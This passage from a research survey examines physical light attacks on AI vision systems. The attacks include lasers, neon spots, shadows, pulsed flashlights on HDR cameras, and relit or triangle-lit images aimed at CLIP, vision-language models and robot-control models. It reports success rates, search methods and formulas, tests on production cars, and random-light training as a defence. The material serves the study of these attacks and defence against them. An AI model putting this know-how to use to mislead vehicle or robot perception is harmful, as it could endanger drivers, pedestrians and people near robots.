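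The LEDs show up best in dim surroundings, but there an automatic camera lengthens its exposure, which blurs the stripes. If the exposure of Lovisotto and colleagues' webcam kept shortening in proportion as the light grew brighter, it would reach 1/500 of a second only at about 2,700 lux, where the LEDs would have far more daylight to overcome. However, Guo and colleagues argue that vehicle cameras usually need exposures below 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. The attack's chances at dusk therefore depend on whether a particular car's camera keeps its exposure that short as the light fades.

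The spinning infrared display needs a longer exposure. In 1/500 of a second, blades turning 50 times a second would complete only a tenth of a turn, so the camera would record a fragment of the pattern. Steady infrared light from a laser or lamp needs no particular exposure or timing.

A camera with a global shutter, which exposes all its rows at once, records no stripes. Guo and colleagues also suggest exposing the rows in a random order, which would scatter the pattern across the picture. Either change would make vehicle cameras more expensive.

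## Why do the models make these mistakes?

Random flickering stripes caused almost no errors in Guo and colleagues' traffic-sign test. By contrast, one fixed laser beam, drawn in the same place on every picture, left an ImageNet classifier with wrong labels on up to 59% of pictures. Some classifiers evidently fail only under carefully chosen light, and others under almost any odd light. There are three main explanations. They can all be true at once, but they predict different things:

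- The light hides features that the classifier relies on. If so, light over those features should do the most damage.
- The light itself looks like a feature of another class. If so, the same light should produce the same few wrong labels on very different pictures, even from a corner.
- The lit picture lies outside the range of lighting in the training data. If so, almost any unusual light should cause errors, and training with such light should remove most of them.

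### Light over the object

In their study of reflected sunlight, Wang and colleagues took a simulated light shape that had fooled the classifier and moved it across the picture in small steps, keeping its other settings fixed. The classifier gave wrong labels mainly when the shape lay on or near the object. In a separate test, the classifier's confidence in the true label fell as the shape became more opaque.

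Duan and colleagues found something similar when they drew a yellow laser beam (580 nanometres) at many angles and heights on 100 pictures that ResNet50 had labelled correctly. Beams through the centre, where the object usually is in ImageNet photographs, were more likely to cause an error.

Both results fit the idea that light hides features, but they don't prove it. Wang and colleagues show the position test for only one picture. The search chose the shape's other settings after it had chosen a position, so those settings may just suit that position. A shape over the object also adds new features while it covers old ones.

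These effects are easier to separate when the light falls away from the object. Duan and colleagues put a beam in the corner of a picture, where it didn't cover the object, and the classifier's top label still changed, to "bubble" in one case and "volcano" in another. Hiding the object therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### What attention maps can and cannot show

The groups behind the laser, reflected-light and neon attacks also used attention maps to see which parts of a picture influenced the label. Wang and colleagues found that the positions where their reflected-light shape fooled the model matched the area highlighted on the clean picture, and that adding the shape weakened the highlighting there. Hu and colleagues found that neon spots in the upper left corner disturbed the map even though the spots were off the object.

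Wang and colleagues used a method called Grad-CAM. Inside the network, each learned feature has its own coarse grid, $B^{(v)}$, which records how strongly that feature appears at each position. Grad-CAM gives each grid one weight, $\alpha_v$, the average gradient of the label's score with respect to the values in that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_v \alpha_v\, B^{(v)}_{ij}\Big)$$

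Grad-CAM gives a feature the same weight at every position, so its map can be wrong. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network whose final layers ignored the lower part of every grid, so the bottom 24% of the picture could not affect the label. Grad-CAM still highlighted objects there, because the features appeared in that area and the weights were positive. Earlier sanity checks, which Grad-CAM passed, had not caught this problem.

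This fault should matter less for ResNet50, the network used in most of the light studies. ResNet50 averages each of its last grids over all positions before it scores the labels, so one weight per grid is correct at that stage. But each cell in those grids depends on a large part of the photograph, so a highlighted cell doesn't identify the exact pixels responsible.

Attention maps also don't show which features in the highlighted area led to the label. If that area moves from a hedgehog to a laser beam, the beam may have hidden the hedgehog's spines, or it may resemble part of another object. To tell which, researchers have to change the picture and check how the label changes. The study of lane detectors and sunlit stripes did this by lowering the stripes' contrast.

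### Light that resembles another class

Duan and colleagues also counted which labels became more common after they added laser beams to ImageNet pictures. For each range of wavelengths, the table shows the label whose share rose most, first among the classifier's top answers and then among its top five:

| Wavelength | Largest rise as top answer | Share before and after | Largest rise in the top five | Share before and after |
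|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380–470 nm (violet to blue) | Feather boa | 0.10% to 2.20% | Feather boa | 0.32% to 8.76% |
| 470–560 nm (blue to green) | Tennis ball | 0.10% to 2.46% | Spotlight | 0.64% to 7.98% |
| 560–650 nm (yellow to red) | Rapeseed | 0.13% to 1.94% | Candle | 0.19% to 6.21% |
| 650–740 nm (red) | Volcano | 0.11% to 2.14% | Goldfish | 0.26% to 6.63% |

The paper's text links "candle" to 380 nanometres, but its table gives a range of 560 to 650 nanometres, which fits the colour of a flame better.

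Most of these labels match the colour of the beam. Tennis balls are yellow-green, rapeseed flowers are yellow and lava is red. In individual examples, too, a king snake under a yellow beam became "corn", and a radio under a red beam became "space heater". Duan and colleagues think that the hedgehog's spines and the blue light together looked like a cardoon, a thistle-like plant.

However, the effect is small compared with all the errors. The label that rose most in each range gained only about 2 percentage points. If these beams caused about as many errors as the fixed beams in Duan and colleagues' other test, that label accounts for roughly 3% to 6% of the wrong answers. Smaller rises in many other labels may add up to more, but no single resemblance explains most of the errors.

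Neon spots produced a narrower range of errors. Hu and colleagues report that most of their simulated attacks ended in a few labels, such as "shower curtain" and "mosquito net". They conclude that the spots resemble those classes more than any others in ImageNet. This is plausible because the simulated spots look like a translucent coloured layer, and both objects are thin fabrics that often hang in front of something else. Single-colour spots often produced the label "jellyfish", and in a physical test, a street sign with a yellow spot on it was classified as "traffic light".

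Another possible reason for these labels is that a classifier must always choose one, and it may favor certain labels whenever a picture contains little clear evidence. "Shower curtain" might then be just as common after blur or random noise. Hu and colleagues don't report that comparison, so their counts show which labels the classifier chooses most often but not whether the neon light resembles those objects.

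The shape of the light may matter as well as its colour. Wang and colleagues show six photographs of prints lit with a rectangle. The classifier labelled a camera "rubber", "laptop" and "television", and an arch bridge "window screen" once and "screen" twice. Nearly all of these labels name flat or rectangular things. But the photographs are selected examples of only two prints, so the idea still needs to be tested in an experiment.

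### How well does light work without a search?

If the models fail mainly because the lighting is unfamiliar, an attacker should hardly need to search for a beam that works. Duan and colleagues tested this by adding the same beam to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and changing only its wavelength. They reported success rates of 34% to 59%.

These figures are hard to interpret, because the paper describes the pictures as randomly collected and doesn't say that ResNet50 had first labelled them correctly. ResNet50's accuracy on clean pictures was 78.19%, so it gets about 22% wrong with no beam at all. If the success rates include those errors, the beam's own effect is smaller. The last column estimates the minimum share of correctly labelled pictures that the beam changed to a wrong label:

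| Wavelength | Reported success | Success minus clean errors | Minimum share of correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 nm | 34.03% | 12.2 points | 15.6% |
| 480 nm | 48.01% | 26.2 points | 33.5% |
| 580 nm | 58.93% | 37.1 points | 47.5% |
| 680 nm | 44.10% | 22.3 points | 28.5% |

A beam one pixel wide had a success rate of 30.80%, only 9 points above the error rate on clean images, though Duan and colleagues call the result impressive.

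Duan and colleagues had also picked the beam's angle, position and width after extensive experiments because those values worked well. Still, the yellow beam probably made nearly half of the correct labels wrong without being adjusted to any particular picture, which is strong evidence that ResNet50 is generally bad at classifying images with bright stripes. The full search reached 95.1%, so adjusting the beam to each picture also matters.

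Wang and colleagues compared their particle swarm with random search, using white triangles. The swarm succeeded on 95.13% of pictures on average and random search on 81.5%. It is tempting to conclude that a random triangle works four times out of five, but random search tries many triangles and needs only one success. If each triangle has a chance $p$ of fooling the classifier and the search tries $N$ independent triangles, the chance of at least one success is

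$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Wang and colleagues say that both methods used the same settings, which allow 2,500 shapes in the first round alone. With that many tries, the success rate would be about 92% even if only one triangle in 1,000 fooled the model. The 81.5% success rate therefore shows that a simple search can find a triangle that works for most pictures, but not that such triangles are common.

They measured success as the share of all test pictures whose label changed, so a change from one wrong label to another would also count.

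### What a sound control would look like

A fair test of the search would start with pictures that the classifier labels correctly. It would compare two versions of each picture, one with the optimised light and one with light of the same area and brightness in a single, randomly chosen position. A physical test would also include a photograph of the object, taken from the same place with the attack light off.

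The error rate with no added light measures the background problem. The increase under random light measures the effect of unusual lighting, and any further increase under light chosen by the search measures what the search contributes. The random and chosen lights need to match in area and brightness, because otherwise the search could cause more errors just by choosing a bigger or brighter light.

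Tests that compare random light with deliberately chosen light have given mixed results. Sato and colleagues' infrared laser worked far less often at random positions than at chosen ones, but in Nichols and Jasper's test on toy figures, a random projected pixel did as well as an optimised one. The explanation may therefore differ between classifiers. Sign classifiers have only a few dozen classes and often train on signs in varied outdoor light, which could make random light less harmful to them.

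The most informative recent control comes from robots, in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. The researchers ran 500 simulated episodes on each of three sets of tasks and drew a new random spotlight for every episode. They then compared the results with a spotlight that they had optimised, and repeated the tests on a model trained with random changes of colour, brightness and sharpness:

| Task set | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight | Retrained model, random | Retrained model, optimised |
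|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

Random spotlights alone caused 62% to 91% of the total drop in the share of tasks that the robot completed, and retraining removed nearly all of it. The researchers conclude that the weakness often comes from poor generalisation rather than a flaw that only a skilled attacker could exploit. Their random lights did not match the optimised light in area or brightness, so part of the extra loss under the optimised light may come from its strength rather than from how well it was chosen.

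In a further test, the researchers removed all colour from the camera pictures. The original model's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 81.2% to zero, while the retrained model still completed 80.1% of tasks. The original model depended on colour, so a coloured spotlight could hide features it needed.

### Natural changes of light

Ordinary lighting can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy even when nobody is attacking. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed 1,000 ImageNet pictures and photographed them under six arrangements of lamps. An earlier dataset, introduced in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), used pictures on a screen with the room lights on or off. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) points out that prints are a more realistic test of ambient light because a screen emits its own.

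The table shows accuracy on the original files, then on photographs of the prints. "Chosen setting" means that software tried several camera settings and kept the photograph that gave the classifier the highest confidence:

| Network | Original files | Automatic exposure | Chosen setting | Best setting in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 17.6% | 43.3% | 63.1% |
| ResNet-50 with more varied training | 87.0% | 36.2% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
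| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 45.5% | 74.4% | 87.9% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 62.8% | 82.9% | 92.8% |

DINOv2-g, a network with 1.1 billion parameters pretrained on 142 million pictures, lost far less accuracy than ResNet-50. More varied training also doubled ResNet-50's accuracy under automatic exposure. Both results support the idea that unfamiliar lighting causes many of the errors. But the experiment mixes the effects of light, printing and camera exposure, and the gains from changing only the camera settings show that exposure accounts for much of the loss.

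Difficult lighting may therefore also account for some of ResNet50's errors in the outdoor tests of lasers and neon lamps.

Unfamiliar light alone does not make every model fail, and larger models can cope well with some of it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) divided pictures into a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares and tested how well 58 vision models could sort them into 16 classes. A ResNet-50 averaged 23.4% accuracy across five strengths of the effect. The best model, a large vision transformer, reached 98.6%, while GPT-4o scored 80.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 84.4% and the best of 19 human participants 63.4%. The patterns are probably very rare in training data, but they were not optimised against any model.

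Training on the pattern helped further, raising one large model's accuracy from 88.2% to 97.8% overall and from 56.6% to 92.5% at the strongest setting.

Darkness remains a problem for many vision-language models. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) simulated dim indoor scenes and camera noise, and checked the simulation against real photographs. The models answered questions less accurately as the scenes got darker, and brightening the pictures with software did not reliably help. In *SynDORBench* (2026), many models passed an F1 score of 0.8 by day, but none reached it at night. (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1.) Small Gemma 3 models did best overall, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems. Dim scenes also contain less information, so they pose a different problem from a bright spot on a well-lit sign.

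According to a common theory, people cope with changing light partly by estimating the colour and strength of the light in a scene and compensating for it. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) tries to build a similar mechanism into a model. It argues that models are still less robust to lighting than people are, even when altered pictures are added to the training data. The checkerboard results show that this gap does not exist for every model and every kind of light.

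### Errors under familiar lighting

Training on the full range of lighting conditions may not be enough to prevent these mistakes. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about 500,000 pictures of three-dimensional objects, choosing the position, direction, size and colour of the lights at random from fixed ranges, and trained classifiers on them. Starting from correctly labelled pictures, they then searched within the same ranges for changes that caused errors. In 42% of cases they found a lighting change that did so, and the average change was only 6.52%. Small changes in camera position caused errors in 71% of cases.

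The classifiers already made many mistakes on new pictures from the same ranges (a ResNet labelled only 75% correctly), so it is not surprising that many errors lay close by. Even so, these errors can't come from lighting outside the training range. Madan and colleagues argue that in data with many dimensions, most examples lie near a true boundary between classes, so a classifier that places the boundary slightly wrong will mislabel some of their neighbours.

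In tests of this idea on simple artificial data with two classes, going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training examples needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. Even after 20,000 of the discovered errors were added to 100,000 training examples, the search still found an error near every correctly classified point.

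## Do the attacks work on whole driving systems and on vision-language models?

Most traffic-sign studies give a classifier pictures already cropped to the sign and count every wrong label as a successful attack. A car's software does much more than label one picture, and a wrong label matters only if it changes what the car does or tells the driver. Few researchers have tried light attacks on production cars or complete driving software, and the broadest test of production cars used stickers, not light.

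### From a label to a driving decision

According to Guo and colleagues, who developed the flickering stripes for traffic signs, a detector usually first finds the sign in the whole camera picture, and a classifier then labels the cropped sign. An attack on the classifier therefore works only if the detector still finds the sign. The stripes had almost no effect on the detector, so the altered sign reached the classifier.

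Later steps combine information over time and from other sources. A tracker links detections of the same object in successive frames, so the software can keep a record of an object for a few seconds after the detector loses it. A map may list the speed limit. Radar or LiDAR may detect an obstacle that the camera missed, though neither normally reads the number on a sign. A planner then decides whether to brake, steer or continue.

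Many cars seem to rely on the camera alone to read signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition. They found no mention of any source except the camera for 12 of the brands.

### What happens when the software takes a vote

Suppose the software labels $n$ frames and acts on the majority. If the attack fools each frame with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it fools more than half of them is

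$$P = \sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table gives the results for 15 frames, which is half a second of video at 30 frames a second:

| Success per frame | More than half of the frames wrong | All 15 frames wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.0% | almost never |
| 40% | 21.3% | almost never |
| 60% | 78.7% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 3.5% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 20.6% |

Voting across frames stops most weak attacks, but it makes strong ones almost certain to succeed if enough of the misclassified frames get the same wrong label. If 40% of frames are classified as "stop" and the rest are split evenly among three other labels, "stop" still gets the most votes.

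Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show the same light on the same sign from nearly the same place. In the extreme case, an attack fools either every frame of an approach or none. If it fools every frame on 30% of approaches, the vote fails 30% of the time instead of 5%. For cases in between, a standard approximation gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative:

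$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two frames. With $\rho = 0.5$, 15 frames are worth only about two. A vote would not have helped against Zhong and colleagues' cardboard shadow, which produced the same wrong speed limit in almost every frame.

### Stickers on four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks, one of them from Eykholt and colleagues, are designed to hide a sign from a detector. Wang and colleagues used them to make stickers for stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour speed limit signs. They did not have the cars' own models, so they tuned each attack on two publicly available types of detector.

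Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on sunny afternoons with 25,000 to 30,000 lux of ambient light. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs correctly. With the stickers, the cars still displayed the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations, and never displayed it in the other two. The overall success rate of the attacks was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on models that the attacks had not been tuned on.

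Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. One used Eykholt and colleagues' attack, which had fooled unfamiliar academic models only 18.9% of the time. The attack that had fooled those models most often, 89.8% of the time, failed on all four cars, although its developers had reported success on a production car. Results on academic models were therefore a poor predictor of which car an attack would fool.

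The overall pattern is much clearer than the result for any single combination. Three drives are weak evidence about one combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. The test did not include light attacks, and the stickers had an advantage over most of those because bright sunshine does not wash stickers out.

### Some cars remember a sign

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they passed it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as if it were there. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed during the whole approach, while one who wants to make a false sign appear needs only one brief success.

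Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack succeeds in each stretch with probability $x$, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With five stretches, the same success rate per stretch leads to very different outcomes:

| Success per stretch | Sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
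|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77.4% | over 99.9% |

In their full formula, the success rate can vary with distance. Eykholt and colleagues' attack on a detector whose weights the attacker knows succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. That stretch lowered the estimated chance of keeping the sign hidden to 6.6%. The formula treats the stretches as independent, which probably makes hiding look harder than it is. In the real cars, every combination either always worked or never did, which suggests that success at one distance usually goes with success at others.

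*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested false signs on production cars, using altered sign designs instead of light. In 97% of drives on a sunny afternoon, the cars displayed a 5-kilometre-an-hour limit or a "children crossing" sign that wasn't there. This result fits the prediction that false signs are easier.

Memory makes some light attacks less practical. Duan and colleagues imagined a laser that turns on just before the camera takes its picture, but a car with this kind of memory may already have read the sign by then. To hide the sign, the light would have to work from the moment the sign becomes readable. Lovisotto and colleagues' projector came close to doing this in dim light, though one of the detectors they tested resisted it better at short range.

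Most light attacks change a sign's label instead of hiding the sign, and Wang and colleagues did not test label changes. If a car keeps its first reading of a sign, the result depends on how well the attack works from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the last few metres before a speed limit sign matter most. Kühr and colleagues' spinning infrared display often worked at 20 metres and failed at 5, so it would work better against a car that keeps its first reading.

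### Light against driving software

Tsuruoka and colleagues' reflective patches and the stripes of sunlight from a slotted canopy both misled working driver-assistance systems.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed a pulsing flashlight at cameras that use high dynamic range (HDR). Such a camera merges several exposures of different lengths so that both bright and dark areas keep their detail. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the camera's software has to merge mismatched images. The result can be darker than it would be without the flashlight.

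A Wyze security camera shows the effect best, because the researchers compared the pulses with steady light and with flashes at random frequencies:

| Light | Median picture brightness | Camera switched to its low-visibility mode |
|---|---|---|
| No added light | 11.2 | not reported |
| Steady light | 68.2 | 0 of 10 trials |
| Random flashing | 81.5 | 0 of 10 trials |
| Timed pulses | 9.0 | 10 of 10 trials |

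The timing mattered for this camera. Other cameras responded differently, and some produced brighter pictures. A camera without HDR also produced severely darkened pictures in 27% to 30% of frames, so merging exposures can't explain every effect.

Domeke and colleagues then tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, running on a comma 3X device in a parked car. They placed the flashlight three metres in front of the camera and level with it. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path, or a red one when an object blocked the way. While the flashlight was pulsing, OpenPilot displayed no path. In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, but a pedestrian became brighter and stood out more.

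The OpenPilot test did not include a comparison with steady light, so ordinary glare might also have removed the path. The car never moved, and the missing path on the screen does not show what the car would have done. The pulses also depend on darkness. With an iPhone, they changed the typical picture brightness by about 60 units at 0 lux, but only 6 units at 27 lux and 5 at 239 lux.

Flashing emergency lights can cause similar trouble without an attacker. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems, including that of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, to film a car fitted with such lights, then ran the videos through four open-source detectors. In the Tesla video, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but fluctuated with the lights on and fell below 0.4 in three of the detectors.

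The detector's confidence depended heavily on the type of lamp. Faster R-CNN gave the car a confidence above 0.9 in 90% of frames with blue lights, but below 0.4 in 20% of frames with red and blue lights. Adding a tracker did not make up for the lost detections, so combining frames does not always repair errors caused by light.

Ambient light again reduced the effect. In a separate test, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.59 in darkness and 0.95 in the brightest daylight. Feldman and colleagues did not have the cars' own software, so they could not tell whether a Tesla would have missed the car.

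### Traffic lights

Traffic lights are supposed to change, so a car cannot use earlier observations to reject a false signal. A map can give a light's location but not its current colour. The car therefore relies on its camera more for traffic lights than for fixed signs.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues aimed a laser at a traffic light and made three recognition models classify green as some form of red. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) points out that they tested only how the models classified the light's state, not whether the software could find the light in a whole scene. Two of the models came from the driving platforms Apollo and Autoware, but the study didn't test the full platforms.

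Yan and colleagues aimed their laser into the camera instead. *Fool the Stoplight* notes that this attack requires the attacker to track the car and synchronise the laser with its camera. It also calls turning green into red the stronger version of the attack, but in Yan and colleagues' test with a moving car, that version succeeded less often than turning red into green, which is more dangerous. Neither study shows a car driving through a red light because of a laser.

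### Relighting pictures for vision-language models

Vision-language models might be expected to cope better with odd lighting, because they train on far more varied pictures than a sign classifier does. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, tested this with simulated lamps in their Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), presented at the ICCV conference. They describe the brightness added at each point $z$ of the picture as

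$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x_i,y_i)\rVert^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

where $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position of lamp $i$, $I_i$ its intensity and $r_i$ its spread. They used three lamps. A generative image model called IC-Light then redrew the picture to match this lighting. The search tried 20 arrangements at a time for up to 200 rounds, and moved towards the arrangements that most reduced the model's confidence in the true label. It also penalised large changes to the picture's appearance and lamps that were too close together.

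The main targets were four versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches each of a list of text labels. Liu and colleagues used 300 photographs and 80 possible labels. Zhao and colleagues later used the same photographs and models to test a small coloured triangle, which they call a Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attack. The table shows the share of pictures that each model still labelled correctly:

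| Simulated light | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Circle of light (Hsiao and colleagues' method) | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Shadow (Zhong and colleagues' method) | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Random relighting | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Optimised relighting (ITA) | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Optimised triangle | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

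The circle and the shadow, which worked well on small sign classifiers, had little effect here. Random relighting alone caused 36% to 62% of the total loss under ITA, so unfamiliar lighting explains a good part of the result. Some of the loss may also come from IC-Light, since a generative model can alter details when it redraws a picture. Redrawing the pictures under even lighting would have measured this, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

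They present the relit pictures as natural, citing scores from GPT-4o. On its four-point scale, the original photographs scored 3.65, randomly relit ones 2.24 to 2.56, and those with optimised relighting 2.11 to 2.17. Optimisation therefore made the pictures look less natural than random relighting did, at least by GPT-4o's scores.

The triangle did far more damage, although it can cover only about 5% of a square picture. It is a half-transparent layer of any colour, including dark colours that a lamp cannot add. Zhao and colleagues don't report results for randomly placed triangles, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

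Their genetic algorithm lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points more when it minimised the logarithm of the confidence instead of the confidence itself. This gap is also hard to explain, because the algorithm picks the candidate with the lower score, and taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the scores. Chance or some other difference between the runs may have caused it.

### Wrong captions and answers

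Both groups then gave the altered pictures to models that write captions and answer questions. They had tuned the pictures on the same type of image encoder that each target model contains, so the results don't show how well the attacks work when the encoder is unknown. GPT-4 judged the answers, with these scores for correctness:

| Model | Normal | Shadow | Random relighting | ITA | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
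| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 67% | 59% | 48% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64% | 64% | 50% | 43% | 26% |
| OpenFlamingo | 45% | 44% | 40% | 19% | 3% |
| BLIP-2, 3.4 billion parameters | 63% | 50% | 48% | 38% | 6% |
| BLIP-2, 4.1 billion parameters | 54% | 54% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| InstructBLIP | 68% | 62% | 57% | 44% | 15% |

The attacks affected captions less than answers to questions. GPT-4 scored how well the captions matched the scene, and these scores fell by about 11 to 16 points under ITA and by 16 to 28 under the triangle. A caption can still be partly right after one mistake, but the answer to a question often depends on a single detail. For example, a model asked to count the bears in one picture answered "about 100" instead of three.

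Only Zhao and colleagues ran a physical test. They used a flashlight to cast the triangle onto everyday objects and filmed each scene for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. In their examples, a backpack was misidentified as a vase, and a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink. They report success rates for individual videos, but not an overall rate, the number of objects tested or the level of ambient light.

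In the digital tests, OpenAI CLIP was the easiest model to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest, but in the example videos of the physical attack, the attack worked better on EVA-CLIP than on OpenAI CLIP. The digital scores are therefore a poor guide to how each model would do under a real flashlight. The videos show that real light can mislead these models, at least in selected scenes.

None of these targets is a current leading model. CLIP dates from 2021, BLIP-2 from 2023 and LLaVA-1.6 from 2024, and the largest of the question-answering models has only 7 billion parameters. Both papers suggest that larger models resist light attacks better, but the models they compare also differ in design and training data. These experiments don't show whether the attacks work on the newest systems.

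### Robots that act on what they see

A vision-language model's wrong answer can cause physical harm if a robot acts on it. In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues tested attacks on the cameras and microphones of robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Three of the camera attacks used light: a laser that blinds the camera, a projected image, and a pulsed laser that adds coloured stripes.

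They simulated each attack at three strengths on four sets of tasks, then tried the attacks on a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a block. The table gives the average share of simulated tasks completed at the highest strength, followed by the number of successes in ten trials with the real arm:

| Light | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.5%; 5 of 10 | 97.1%; 8 of 10 | 94.2%; 10 of 10 | 85.5%; 10 of 10 |
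| Blinding laser | 0%; 0 of 10 | 47.6%; 0 of 10 | 52.8%; 0 of 10 | 61.3%; 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 39.3%; 0 of 10 | 93.3%; 1 of 10 | 91.2%; 1 of 10 | 84.2%; 0 of 10 |
| Laser stripes | 5.9%; 0 of 10 | 83.0%; 0 of 10 | 76.1%; 3 of 10 | 77.5%; 0 of 10 |

The physical results for projected images differ from the simulated ones, although Lu and colleagues say that the physical results agree closely with the simulation. The simulated projection hardly affected three of the four models, but the real one stopped them in at least nine of ten trials. The real light may have been stronger than the simulated light. The models had also learned the real task from only one hour of recorded movements, which may have made them less robust.

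The attacked arms dropped objects, hit their surroundings, grasped the wrong thing or moved erratically. These results are stronger than a wrong label because the researchers measured whether the robot finished its task. But ten trials of one simple task cannot give precise failure rates, and Lu and colleagues report no figures for ambient light. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are newer than most of the vision-language models in the other two studies.

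### Has anyone used such an attack outside research?

The research on light attacks appears to contain no documented case of someone using an optimised light pattern to make a vehicle misread a sign. Feldman and colleagues discuss 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. These crashes were not attacks, and investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The US road safety agency told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights.

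*They See Me Rollin'* (2021), a study of rolling-shutter cameras, cites a report in *The Independent* that protesters in Hong Kong used lasers to avoid facial recognition cameras. A person can dazzle a camera this way without having access to a model or searching for a pattern.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks. Light leaves no mark on a sign, so an investigator would probably need the car's video to discover one.

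## Which defences reduce the success of light attacks?

If unfamiliar light causes many of the errors, adding such light to the training pictures should prevent some of them. The papers that introduced the laser, shadow and neon attacks all tested this defence by running their searches again on the retrained classifiers. Many tests of other defences only reuse old attack pictures. This is a much easier test because light tuned on one network often fails on another, so almost any new network can look well defended.

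### Training with random light

The standard way to make a classifier more robust is adversarial training. At each step, the software attacks the current classifier and then trains it to label the attacked picture correctly:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \ell\big(x_{adv}(\theta),\, y;\, w\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong its answer is. Searching for the worst light takes a lot of computation. The laser search needed 834 queries per picture on average, and ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million pictures. Attacking each picture once would take about a billion queries, and training normally goes through the whole set dozens of times.

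The three groups used random light instead:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Theta}\Big[\ell\big(x_{adv}(\theta),\, y;\, w\big)\Big]$$

Adding random simulated light or shadow to training pictures takes little more computation than ordinary training, but the pictures rarely contain the patterns that would do the most harm. Duan and colleagues added a random beam to each training picture with a probability of 50%. Zhong and colleagues gave every picture a new random triangular shadow and a new random $k$ in each round of training. Hu and colleagues made a fixed set of 1.35 million pictures by adding simulated neon spots in 27 colours to 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

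| Light and classifier | Attack success before and after | Average queries before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam, ResNet50 | 95.1% → 77.2% | 834 → 2,576 | 78.19% → 78.40% |
| Shadow, LISA-CNN | 98.3% → 59.1% | 91 → 850 | 99.63% → 99.56% |
| Shadow, GTSRB-CNN | 90.5% → 74.4% | 127 → 465 | 99.00% → 98.91% |
| Neon spots, ResNet50 | 84.4% → 70.7% | 190 → 354 | not given |

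Zhong and colleagues report the same shadow results as the percentage of attacks that failed, which rose from 1.73% to 40.93% on LISA and from 9.53% to 25.57% on GTSRB.

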